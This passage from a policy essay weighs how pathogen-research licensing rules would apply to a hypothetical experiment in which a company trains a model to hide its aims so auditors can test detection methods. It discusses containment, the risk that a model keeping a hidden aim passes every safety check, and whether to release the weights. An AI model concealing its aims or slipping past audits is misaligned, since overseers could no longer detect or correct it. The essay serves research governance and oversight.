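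The July 2026 policy is a poor guide here because it can punish honest mistakes, and AI developers will often be surprised by what they have made. If Anthropic had expected a large fine for anything it found in those 141,006 runs, it would have had a reason not to search them. Disclosure already carries some legal risk. Axios reported that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack.

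A licensing scheme should reduce penalties for companies that promptly report a problem and fix it, and keep the heaviest penalties for concealment, false statements and unlicensed training. The reduced penalties should not apply to repeated failures, because a company could otherwise abuse them by reporting the same fault again and again.

### An example: a model that hides its aims

Suppose an AI company wants to train a model to conceal its aims, so that a separate team can try to detect them. The company will use its own money, train a medium-sized model and keep it off the internet.

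*Model Organisms of Misalignment* argues that a model good at deception will also evade the tests meant to catch it, so researchers should start with models they know to be deceptive. In *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, a researcher compares this to recreating a disease in mice to understand it. *AuditBench* (2026) uses models with hidden behaviours to compare auditing methods, so the example is close to existing research.

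The company can complete much of a select agent registration form. It can name the lead scientist, staff, computing site and purpose, and the FBI can check the people it names.

It is hard to say whether the rules would cover the model. Before the experiment it is an ordinary model that would not be on any list. A regulator could list the kind of model the experiment produces, as HHS did for SARS chimeras, but that entry would be harder to apply. A laboratory can tell from genetic material whether it has made a chimera, whereas concealment is a matter of degree. Even a customer service program that keeps its instructions confidential is hiding something, and the possession rules offer no method for deciding how much concealment should count.

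The company must also write a safety plan that suits the hazard. A laboratory can consult the CDC and NIH manual, but no federal equivalent matches AI models to containment measures. Staff training is also difficult, because the test is worthless if the people looking for the hidden aim already know what it is. The company could avoid this problem by fully briefing a cleared safety officer outside the testing team.

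The hardest problem is confirming that the model is safe when the project ends. A laboratory can kill its anthrax and test that nothing grows. The company could retrain its model to remove the hidden aim, but a model that still had the aim might pass every check. The company is running the experiment because nobody has a reliable test for hidden aims. Until one exists, it would have to delete the weights or keep them under guard.

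The ITPRB could not review the proposal because no federal money is involved. This example therefore assumes that Congress has created an AI equivalent with the same definitions and power over private research.

The proposal closely fits one of the seven outcomes in the July 2026 policy, which is making an agent harder to detect. Because the company seeks that outcome, the project would be banned outright if the consequences could be serious enough. If the company instead trained a model normally and waited to see whether it became deceptive, the project could go to review, although the researchers would know less about what they had made. A rule based on intention would therefore forbid the more controlled experiment and allow the less controlled one.

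Reviewers would also have to decide how serious the consequences could be. A medium-sized model with no internet access can probably do little harm, but, as with the tuberculosis project, the policy doesn't specify whether reviewers should assume that the precautions work. Anthropic mistakenly believed that its test models were offline. If reviewers assume that containment could fail, the potential harm depends on what else the model can do, particularly whether it can hack.

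The benefit is just as uncertain. A 2025 paper by Julian Minder and colleagues, cited in *AuditBench*, reports that narrow fine-tuning (extra training on a limited task) leaves clearly readable traces inside a model. If so, a method that catches the company's model might miss one that became deceptive in some other way. The experiment could still show which methods fail even on an easy case. The July 2026 policy requires a risk-benefit assessment but gives reviewers no scale for comparing that kind of knowledge with a small chance of serious harm.

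The policy barely covers publication. A paper about the results would help other researchers, but releasing the weights would give everyone the deceptive model itself. A licence should therefore treat releasing the weights as a transfer and require separate approval for it.

A sensible regulator would probably approve this project if someone outside the team confirmed that the model is offline, tests showed that it has little hacking ability, and the company agreed to delete the weights by a set date and not publish them. For a model this limited, approval could take days. The regulator could reserve the 90-day review for frontier models and any model with access to outside systems. The regulator would first need technical standards for judging isolation and hacking ability, which it could not take from either pathogen system.
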